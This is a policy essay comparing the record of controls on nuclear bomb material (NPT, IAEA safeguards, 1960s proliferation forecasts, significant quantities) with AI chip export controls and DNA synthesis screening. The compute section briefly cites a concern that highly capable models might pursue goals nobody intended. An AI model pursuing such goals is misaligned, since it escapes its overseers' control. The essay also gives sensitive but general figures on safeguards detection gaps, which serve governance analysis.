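# Why controls on nuclear bomb material have lasted, and how AI compute and DNA synthesis compare

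## Fissile material and what it means to control an input

Fissile material is material that can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. The two kinds used in weapons are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium, which chemical plants extract from used reactor fuel. Every nuclear weapon contains at least one of them. Neither exists in nature in a usable form, and making them in quantity takes specialised industrial plants. Since 1945 governments have controlled the material through treaties, inspections, export rules and guarded stores. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

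People well outside the nuclear field are now interested in controlling dangerous products by controlling something their makers need. Advanced artificial intelligence runs on chips that very few companies can manufacture. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus without a sample of it might have to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. It is hard to judge in advance whether controls on either input would last, and controls on fissile material provide one of the longest records for comparison.

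### Two routes to bomb material

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in turn. Reactor operators hold this chain reaction steady, but in a bomb it has to multiply almost instantly, before the heat blows the material apart. That can happen only where fissile nuclei are packed closely enough for each split to cause more than one other. Natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary gives the share as about 0.7%, or roughly seven kilograms per tonne. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which only fast neutrons can split.

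Enrichment raises that share. It is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, and their weights differ by little more than 1%. Almost all plants now use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall. One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators link many into cascades. The industry uses separative work units (SWU) to measure both how much enrichment a job needs and how much a plant can do in a year.

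Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium with 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Most power reactors burn fuel at 3–5%, and some new designs need a grade between 5% and 20%, which the industry calls HALEU. The 20% line is regulatory, because the same centrifuges can produce both LEU and HEU. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) pointed out in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that a plant big enough to fuel a single commercial reactor could also make HEU for dozens of weapons a year.

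The other route uses a reactor. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces, but when uranium-238 captures a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some. The plutonium sits inside the spent fuel among waste products so radioactive that workers have to handle the fuel by remote control, behind heavy shielding. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and takes the plutonium out. Chemical separation works here because plutonium and uranium are different elements.

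The IAEA classes HEU and plutonium as "direct use" material, meaning that a weapon-maker could use them without further enrichment or more time in a reactor. Uranium-233, which reactors can make from thorium, is also in this group but has mattered much less. Plutonium still inside spent fuel counts too, though the agency treats it as needing more time and effort. LEU and natural uranium are "indirect use" material, which needs at least one more difficult step before it could be used in a weapon. Most of the control system concentrates on that step, and therefore on enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and the material they produce.

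### Why the material is the obstacle

Wood and colleagues call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes lack of access to it as the main technical barrier. Weapon design has seemed a lesser obstacle since the 1960s, largely because of an experiment at the US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California.

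Officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever unknown state would build the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that collects declassified records, has published what the government has released about the project. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory took two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and told them to design a credible weapon from public literature. They could get unclassified computing help but no secret information. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. A committee of overseers communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody's reactions could give away an answer. Managers had planned for one year, but the work ran until the spring of 1967 and took about three person-years. An internal State Department notice then described the result as a workable design.

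Three young physicists produced the design on paper, but the cost estimate in the laboratory's summary report bears more directly on control. C. R. Henry, who compiled the report, judged plutonium production to be the major expense of an Nth country's programme. The plants would typically cost $60 million in the money of the day, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

The quality of their design is disputed. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, objected that government reviewers had blacked out every passage that would settle the question. In the fragments that survive, laboratory experts wrote that their own calculations disagreed with the designers' figures and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein concluded that people should stop citing the experiment as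 proof that design is easy. Records that the National Security Archive released in 2025 slightly strengthen the case that the design was good. In them, James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, tells officials that the project succeeded, though his reasons remain secret. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have managed it, since these three ranked in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

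So the experiment is weak evidence about how hard design is on its own. It is better evidence about how hard design is compared with the other steps, and Wellerstein agrees with the people he criticises that a paper design is a long way from producing the material and assembling a working device. Later history supports this, since weapon design information is easy to copy, yet states that obtained it have often still failed to get a bomb.

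### How states control the material

The system centres on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The treaty is a bargain between two groups of states. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to give weapons to anyone or help others make them. Every other party promises not to acquire them and accepts IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, Article IV preserves all parties' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises help from those able to give it, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 under a clause that requires three months' notice.

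The treaty does not forbid a state without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, provided the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can check the material. A government can therefore legally come close to being able to build a bomb, and much of the argument about particular countries since the 1990s has been about how close they should be allowed to get.

Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records with which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors look for missing declared material, secret production at declared plants, and undeclared plants and stocks. One measure they use is the "significant quantity", the amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. Wood and colleagues stress that inspectors cannot stop a government that has decided to build a weapon. They try to notice early enough for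 other governments to act, and the prospect of early discovery is supposed to deter the attempt. Safeguards therefore depend on both timely warning and someone willing to respond to it.

Article III of the treaty also bars parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. Exporting countries coordinate the details through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each government is solely responsible for guarding its own stocks against theft. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, the IAEA advises on physical protection when a government asks but has no legal authority over it.

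The bargain is under strain. The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to produce no agreed document. As the Arms Control Association (2026) reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft to the delegates because he could see that there was no consensus. The largest obstacle was a line declaring that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American delegates insisted on the line. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and the 2015 conference failed over a proposed conference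 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concluded more narrowly that review conferences should not centre on regional quarrels, even if they cannot ignore them, because a single such quarrel had sunk each of the three conferences. The legal position has not changed. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and IAEA inspections rest on each state's own agreement with the agency, so neither depends on a conference document. But in the dispute over Iran, each side accused the other of breaking the deal that makes inspection worth accepting. Many delegations wanted the document to record concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, while Iran complained that nuclear-armed states had bombed plants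 under inspection. Six months later Khotcholava (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which together make up the whole bargain.

### What makes an input governable

Fissile material is a chokepoint, meaning an input that a dangerous product needs and few can supply, so controlling it controls the product. Physics guarantees that a fission bomb will always need fissile material, but the number of suppliers depends on industry and politics and can change.

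*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make an input practical to control. The list was meant for AI chips, but it fits uranium and plutonium well enough to use for all three cases.

The first property, detectability, is whether outsiders can find the input being produced or used. Fissile material gives off radiation, and the older enrichment plants used huge amounts of electricity, but centrifuge plants are much easier to hide. The biggest AI data centres are conspicuous, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres drawing more than roughly 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

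Excludability means that whoever holds the input can keep other people from using it. A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, and a chip running one calculation is unavailable for another. Any number of people can use a published algorithm or a leaked weapon design at the same time. Quantifiability is how easily the input can be measured. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, and a regulator can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

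The remaining property is concentrated supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list, by contrast, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In this respect, at least in 2024, compute looked easier to control than the nuclear trade.

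### Compute and made-to-order DNA

Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, counted in operations. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. Sastry and colleagues worry that highly capable models could help people design pathogens or write destructive computer viruses, and might come to pursue goals that nobody intended. The main control so far is US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. No international agency inspects data centres as the IAEA inspects enrichment plants. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to enriched uranium. They also identify a gap in compute controls that has no nuclear counterpart. Because a model is a file, a developer can release it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters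 anyone can download, copy and run. Its users need far less computing power than its makers did, and export controls on chips do little to stop them.

DNA synthesis is the manufacture of DNA from chemical ingredients to a sequence that the customer sends in as text. Laboratories and drug companies order such DNA every day for ordinary research. The fear is that somebody could order the genetic material of a dangerous virus without needing access to the few guarded collections that hold samples. The main defence is synthesis screening, in which a company checks who the customer is and compares the order with sequences of concern before shipping. Sequences of concern are those that screening rules treat as dangerous because of the organism or function they belong to. Screening began as a voluntary practice among larger firms, and companies still vary in how thoroughly they do it. Weighing materials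 would be of little use, because the raw chemicals are ordinary and a dangerous order may weigh no more than a harmless one. Screening instead controls a service and the information that passes through it.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on AI that explicitly draw on nuclear history. They cover the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Critics in this literature stress that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to monitor, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments have no shared view of the danger like the one Hiroshima produced. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts for thinking about rivalry and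 restraint, helps identify what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals, such as international ownership of key resources, thinkable.

Her defence holds for those uses because none of them needs the two fields to be closely alike. Predicting whether a control will last takes more than a general resemblance, because the fields must be alike on the particular points that make the control work. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, grant that bombs and advanced models both need finite physical inputs, but argue that the nuclear case is far easier because a hard line separates civil from military work, with bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing serving no peaceful purpose. That line is blurrier than they claim. Some countries reprocess fuel to recycle the plutonium in power reactors, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make HEU. A weaker form of their contrast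 with AI still holds, because an inspector can measure how far uranium has been enriched, while no comparable measurement shows whether somebody is using a model for medicine or for poison.

The four properties of Sastry and colleagues describe an input at one moment. They say much less about the following decades, and Sastry and colleagues themselves expect better hardware and software to erode many controls on compute. Judging whether a control will last means asking about change as well, and the questions can be put as eight tests:

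1. Has the control held so far, compared with what informed people expected?
2. Can regulators draw a threshold that keeps its meaning, whether in kilograms, operations or listed sequences?
3. Can outsiders find production that nobody has declared?
4. Can inspectors account for declared material closely enough to notice a loss?
5. Do the suppliers stay few, and do they keep to common rules?
6. When somebody breaks the rules, can governments discover it and repair the damage?
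7. Can legitimate users switch to something safer, so that less of the dangerous input is in circulation?
8. Is a cheaper route opening up that would let a newcomer bypass the chokepoint?

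## Checking whether the control has held: forecasts of the 1960s and the count today

Controls on bomb material have worked if fewer states have the bomb than would have had it without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so people usually compare today's count with old forecasts. They credit the controls because President John F. Kennedy feared 25 nuclear powers and there are nine. The comparison is worth making, but Kennedy's number was among the highest forecasts. Intelligence analysts working for him expected far fewer nuclear powers, and several countries that every forecaster listed could have built a bomb but did not want one.

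### Whom the forecasters expected

American intelligence agencies began regular forecasts of which countries might build nuclear weapons in 1957, and the National Security Archive (2005) has published the first ten years of them. In the 1957 estimate, analysts thought up to ten countries could produce weapons on a small scale, and they gave Japan an even chance of doing so. They were almost certain that "an increasing number of countries" would have the bomb within a decade. By the end of 1967, three more countries had it: France, China and Israel.

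Politicians forecast larger numbers. In a televised debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, Kennedy said that ten, fifteen or twenty nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Four had already tested a weapon when he spoke, and only China joined them by that date. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, Kennedy (1963), by then president, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. He was answering a question about talks on a nuclear test ban, and said this might happen "unless we are successful". That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground, so the talks partly succeeded.

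Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's alarm to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had sent him five weeks earlier. In Lavoy's summary, McNamara expected China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel to acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, which would have raised the number of nuclear states from four to twelve. He thought many others could follow soon afterwards, because the cost of acquiring weapons might fall by a factor of two to five.

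The table in McNamara's memorandum differs from that list. It has no row for South Africa and marks Australia's timetable "unclear", while it gives Canada one to two years to a first test and Italy five to six. It also has a column for motivation, which turned out to be a better guide than the timetable to which states would build the bomb. Among states that had not yet tested, McNamara's staff rated only China's motivation "high". They rated Israel and Egypt "moderate to high", West Germany "moderate", and Canada, which could have tested sooner than any of the others except China, "very low". Of the four states rated most motivated, China and Israel later built the bomb. India was the only other state in the table that later did so.

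Four months later, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) listed eight countries with the physical and financial means to develop weapons within ten years. Lavoy, who had only a censored copy, presumed that these were the eight he had named from McNamara. The fuller text that the agency released in 2026 lists Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa. The CIA analysts believed that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try unless outsiders deterred it. They wrote that the other six had kept to peaceful work. Overall, they forecast no widespread proliferation over the next ten years.

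The forecasters were right, sometimes impressively so. They thought China would most likely hold its first nuclear test in late 1964 or later, and it did so in October 1964. But they based that date on a plutonium reactor they had seen in aerial photographs, and the device China exploded used highly enriched uranium.

According to the Wilson Center, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, US analysts who finished a new estimate within days of that test still expected no widespread proliferation, but now thought India was likely to develop weapons. They put the odds at better than even "within the next few years", according to the National Security Archive. India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, nearly ten years later.

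President Lyndon Johnson also asked a panel under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, what the government should do. In early 1965 this Committee on Nuclear Proliferation told him that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". It thought that an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably lead Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to decide to build their own, after which it would be unrealistic to expect Germany to hold back. Without energetic action, the spread might begin to accelerate within months. The committee recommended a non-proliferation treaty, a full test ban, stricter safeguards on civil nuclear programmes, and economic penalties strong enough to reverse a decision to build. Governments adopted a good part of that programme, including the treaty, so the fact that the feared spread did not happen does not show that the committee was wrong.

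*The Likelihood of Further Nuclear Proliferation* (January 1966) forecast that India would start a weapons programme within several years and treated Israel as a serious contender. It named Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the most likely to want weapons over the next decade, though all three would need "substantial outside help". According to the Wilson Center's summary, the paper overestimated India and underestimated Israel. Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967, according to the historian Avner Cohen.

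| Forecast | Whom they expected, and by when | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US analysts, 1957 | Up to ten countries able; "an increasing number" armed by 1967 | None stated | Three more by 1967 |
| Kennedy, October 1960 | 10 to 20 nations with a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 | None stated | Five |
| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight more by 1973, about twelve in all | Memorandum compared futures with and without a test ban | China and Israel, six in all |
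| Kennedy, March 1963 | 10 by 1970; 15 or 20 by 1975 | Unless diplomacy succeeded | Six in 1970; seven in 1975, counting India's 1974 device |
| CIA, June 1963 | China under way, Israel likely; nothing widespread by 1973 | Israel, unless deterred | Correct |
| US analysts, October 1964 | India within a few years; nothing widespread by 1974 | None stated | India tested in 1974 |
| Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, 1965 | A chain reaction from India or Japan, perhaps within months | Unless governments acted | No chain reaction; the NPT opened in 1968 |
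| US analysts, January 1966 | India in several years; Israel a contender; Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa wanting weapons | Outside help for the last three | All but Egypt built weapons, most of them later |

Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) surveys sixty years of such forecasts and finds them far too pessimistic, with independent experts doing worse than the intelligence agencies. The forecasters named every country that eventually built the bomb, but they were poor at predicting when. Some forecasts were too optimistic, such as a CIA report circulated five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Yusuf blames the early pessimism partly on a mistaken belief that technology, more than intent, decided who would build the bomb. His claim that US intelligence "completely missed" China's progress is too harsh on the 1963 estimate.

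The forecasts have another weakness as a yardstick. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials have long viewed the nuclear past and future through a single "proliferation paradigm", which shapes what they notice. Potter, in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, similarly argues that predictions of a cascade take too little account of research on why governments gave up the bomb. If forecasters assume that states will build whatever they can, every state that holds back looks like a success for policy. The CIA's 1963 estimate is therefore a better baseline for judging what the controls achieved, and the shortfall against it is very small.

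### The count in 2026

The nine armed states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, while the stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year. Controls on which states have the bomb have had little to do with how many warheads those states keep.

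When the NPT opened for signature in July 1968, six states had nuclear weapons, counting Israel. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them since. So about one state acquired nuclear weapons every four years up to 1968, and one every fourteen or fifteen years afterwards. No new state has acquired them since North Korea's first test in 2006.

These figures depend on what counts as a nuclear power. The JCPA, a policy institute in Jerusalem, described the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 as raising the number from five to seven, which leaves out Israel, a state that has never acknowledged its weapons. India could enter the list in 1974, when it exploded what it called a peaceful device, or in 1998, when it declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. If only declared arsenals count, the control seems to hold perfectly for three decades after 1964 and then fail suddenly. Counting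 every state that had built at least one device shows a more gradual spread and is more accurate.

South Africa is the only state to have made its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Lavoy dates its crash programme to 1973. The programme produced six bombs that aircraft could carry, and the government ended it in 1989 and dismantled the bombs. American analysts had judged in 1966 that South Africa would need substantial foreign help, underestimating what it could do alone.

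Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons, but they had inherited them when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and left thousands of warheads on their territory. All three joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads went back to Russia in 1996. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes for the long-range missiles, so how far the three ever "had" the bomb is arguable. Diplomacy prevented the breakup from turning one nuclear state into four. Controls on enrichment and reprocessing played no part, because the material was already inside finished weapons.

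A longer list of states looked into the bomb and stopped. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* uses a dataset by Philipp Bleek that sorts programmes into exploration, pursuit and acquisition. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany stayed at exploration, while Brazil and Argentina reached a limited form of pursuit. Montgomery points out that states in the same category could differ a good deal, since Sweden got much further than Japan. The Swedish military ran a covert weapons research programme for years. Lavoy describes how President Nasser of Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, and both refused.

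### Why so few states have the bomb

Five of the eight countries on the CIA's list never built a weapon: Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. They account for most of the gap between what officials feared and what happened, so it matters what stopped them.

Getting bomb material was an obstacle for some countries. Sweden and Canada had reactors but no plant to extract plutonium from the fuel. West Germany had no such plant either, no large reactors and little uranium of its own. Italy was building three power reactors. Two of them needed enriched fuel, which Italy could get only under safeguards, so the analysts ruled those two out for weapons. In that case the control on material worked as its designers intended. But the third reactor could have run on imported natural uranium, and the analysts thought all five countries could test a device within one to six years of deciding to.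 Canada, they wrote, had stayed out "by choice". Only time and "self-imposed restraints" stood in the way of the candidates other than China and Israel.

Political scientists have tried to explain this restraint. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), argued that few leaders truly want the bomb. He scored the outlook of leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India from their speeches. Those who decided to build it tended to be what he called oppositional nationalists, who feared a foreign enemy and took great pride in their nation's ability to stand up to it. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen compared East Asia with the Middle East and found that leaders who relied on trade and foreign investment to stay in power, as in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had more to lose from a weapons programme than leaders of closed economies.

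Both accounts fit the five countries well. They are less convincing as alternatives to the explanation that controls worked, because whether a government wants a bomb depends partly on what one would cost. Lavoy reports that American analysts who reviewed the 1960s forecasts in 1985 concluded that the incentives to build had been weaker than people once thought. But they added that nearly every change in the previous decade, including safeguards and export rules, had raised the cost of a weapon or lowered the expected gain.

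Alliances may have done more than either. In 1963 the CIA's analysts expected German interest in a national bomb to rise if Germans stopped trusting the United States to use nuclear weapons in their defence. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, name American security commitments as one of the three main barriers to the bomb, alongside treaties and the threat of penalties such as sanctions. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argued that sanctions work mainly by deterring governments from starting a programme, an effect the usual count of successes misses. Since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible, governments that depend on the United States have known that seeking a bomb would bring sanctions, and most have never started. Only governments with little to lose from sanctions go ahead,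 which is why sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way.

Miller's own cases, South Korea and Taiwan, also show why the effect of alliances is hard to separate from the effect of controlling material. American officials used each country's dependence on US protection to stop it acquiring the means to separate plutonium. South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976. The officials had leverage because of the alliance, and the plant was a specific, visible purchase they could oppose.

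In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman modelled a bargain in which each superpower gains by keeping the bomb from its own clients, provided the other does the same. Events in the 1960s support this explanation. Some of Kennedy's officials wanted a joint strike with the Soviet Union on China's nuclear plants, and Moscow refused, according to Lavoy. In 1963 the CIA's analysts thought the Soviet wish to stop the spread would be too weak to change Soviet policy much. Five years later the two governments were jointly sponsoring the NPT, and the rate at which new states got the bomb fell. This explanation is the most worrying for the future, because Brewer and colleagues already see rivalry between Washington, Moscow and Beijing affecting their cooperation on non-proliferation.

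Other governments wanted the bomb but could not build it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) traces the failures of Iraq and Libya largely to weak states, whose rulers had undermined the institutions needed to run a complex project. Montgomery also points to tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers learn by doing and cannot write down. Governments passed sensitive nuclear technology to other states at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success, because drawings and parts do not convey that skill. Dictators who rule personally seem to seek the bomb more often than other rulers but get it less often.

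### What the numbers can and cannot settle

In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Hymans counted dedicated nuclear weapons projects. Seven countries launched one before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one after 1970, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's case was still open. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided only about once in a hundred times. Hymans attributes the change to management, since the later projects ran in countries where political leaders meddled with their scientists. But those projects also faced safeguards, suppliers' export rules and, in Iraq's case, an Israeli air raid on a reactor in 1981. Because these changes came at about the same time, we can't tell from the count which of them caused the drop in success.

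Larger statistical studies compare countries year by year. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 to find what distinguished those that explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. Economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power protector and weak ties to the world economy were all strongly associated with proliferation. Miller's analysis covered 1950 to 2000 and added a new dataset of American sanctions. Together, the results favour the explanations based on security and economic dependence.

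Only ten states have ever built a nuclear weapon, so even a dataset with thousands of country-years contains just ten cases of acquisition. A common statistical rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each factor tested, so the data on acquisition are enough to test roughly one explanation, and scholars have offered at least five. Studies of who pursued a bomb have more cases, but their results depend on how researchers classify programmes like Sweden's. Some programmes may also have stayed secret, and those deterred before they began leave no trace.

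The effect of controls on nuclear material is hard to measure because safeguards and export rules spread to almost every country within a few years, leaving no comparable group of countries without them. The effect of an alliance is easier to measure because some countries have one and others do not.

On this evidence, control of material explains little of why Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not build bombs. It probably explains more about the poorer or more isolated states that tried later, for which making the material was the slowest step, though Scott Kemp argues that simple centrifuges have since removed most of that technical barrier. The greatest contribution of control may have been indirect. Because a bomb takes years of visible industrial effort, allies and rivals have had time to notice the effort and something definite to object to. Such warning did not stop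 India. In 1963 the CIA's analysts described how a reactor supplied by Canada could give India plutonium for one or two weapons a year, and how India could free itself from the controls on the reactor within about two years. Governments did not act effectively on the warning, and in 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor.

### Scoring chip controls and DNA screening

A good early record is weak evidence that a control will last. The broad US controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China, introduced in October 2022, are four years old. When the NPT was that old, in 1972, no new state had built the bomb since the treaty opened for signature, but India carried out a nuclear test two years later.

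Officials also framed the aim differently. Shortly before the controls began, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the country should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Counting the countries that have a technology doesn't measure a lead. Measuring it would require tracking how many months separate the best Chinese models from the best American ones, and how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy or make. These two measures can diverge, because a developer short of chips can still catch up by using them more efficiently or by building on someone else's open-weight model.

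Fewer states have nuclear weapons than forecasters in the 1960s expected, and the largest part of the gap comes from governments that could have built a bomb and preferred not to. This makes the nuclear record less encouraging for compute controls than it first seems, because nearly every government and technology company that can afford advanced chips wants more of them. Compute controls can work only by denying access, and they face a determined buyer with a large industry of its own, for which the closest nuclear equivalent was China in the 1960s.

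Denial can also weaken itself over time. Montgomery asks whether export controls in general merely show buyers which equipment is worth having, and whether continued sales might give the seller more leverage by keeping buyers dependent and discouraging them from making their own. A chip control could therefore look successful for several years while pushing its target to build a rival supply. To judge it fairly, forecasters would have to write down now what they expect by a fixed date, such as 2032, with and without the controls. Kennedy forecast only what would happen without controls, so people still argue about what his number proved.

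Failure should also be defined in advance. A reasonable definition for chips is that Chinese companies can make or buy enough advanced chips to train models as good as the best American ones while the controls are in force. Smuggling on a smaller scale would be a breach, and the next thing to check would be whether enforcement improved. If Chinese developers reached the same level with far fewer chips, the controls would have failed in their purpose even though they kept chips scarce.

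Screening of DNA orders has a longer record. Several of the larger companies formed a consortium with common screening rules in 2009, and there is no public case of an attack using DNA bought from a company. If the chance of an attack in any year is p, the chance of seeing none in 17 years is (1 − p)¹⁷, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 16%. At the usual 5% significance level, the record is therefore compatible with a risk as high as about one attack every six years.

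Motivation distorts the record of DNA screening in the opposite direction from that of compute controls. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, and fewer still have the laboratory skill, so the absence of attacks may owe as little to screening as Canada's lack of a bomb owed to safeguards. Test orders, in which researchers send companies requests that ought to raise questions and count how many are filled, are more informative. An attack would reveal a failure far too late. The equivalent of a significant quantity of nuclear material going missing is a company shipping a sequence of concern to an unchecked customer, whether or not harm follows. DNA screening does not yet meet that standard, because companies still differ in how carefully they screen and a buyer needs only one careless seller.

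## Setting a threshold: exact amounts for bomb material, shifting lines for compute and DNA

Inspectors can report a breach only if the rules define one. For fissile material, the rules use an enrichment level, a set of weights, and the time a weapon-maker would need to make a bomb from each kind of material. The IAEA has kept the same weights since the 1970s. Lawmakers have tried to set similar thresholds for AI by counting computing operations, and governments and DNA companies have tried minimum order lengths and lists of dangerous sequences. Both groups have found it harder than nuclear regulators did to find thresholds that last.

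### How officials drew the nuclear lines

The 20% boundary between LEU and HEU exists because an explosive chain reaction needs steeply more metal as the share of uranium-235 falls. Officials judged long ago that below 20% a weapon would be too bulky to be practical. The amount needed changes smoothly, so uranium at 19.9% behaves almost exactly like uranium at 20.1%, but the IAEA treats only the second as direct-use material. Fuel makers legally use uranium enriched to just below the line, and the usual low-enriched fuel for research reactors is enriched to 19.75%.

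Some physicists think the line is now too high. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, pointed out that the old judgement suited research reactors, which hold little fuel. Some planned power reactors would hold tonnes of HALEU, which they argued might be enough for a crude weapon without further enrichment. They thought an enrichment ceiling of 10% to 12% would be far safer.

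The significant quantities are also round numbers chosen by experts. They include the material a weapon-maker would lose during conversion and machining, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses. For each one, the IAEA estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, and sets a target for how soon inspectors should notice a loss.

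| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU as oxide or another pure compound | The same | One to three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU inside spent fuel | The same | One to three months | Three months |
| LEU and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

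According to the IAEA text quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the conversion times assume that a state already has the secret workshops it needs, has tested its processes on substitute materials, and has built and assembled the non-nuclear parts. On those assumptions, inspectors should notice a loss in roughly the time conversion takes. The agency accepts longer intervals where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activity.

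The table departs from that principle for the most dangerous material. A state could turn HEU metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, while inspectors aim to notice its loss within a month, so the state could have a weapon before they notice. The risk is a little lower than this suggests, because the estimate pessimistically assumes that every other part is ready, and few states would have them all. But a government planning to break out would have good reason to prepare them.

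The weights have drawn the most criticism. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's figures were several times too high. Their main point was that no single weight can be right, because the amount a bomb needs depends on the builder's skill and the size of explosion wanted. A weight suited to a cautious beginner is too high for a more capable state, which could build a bomb with less.

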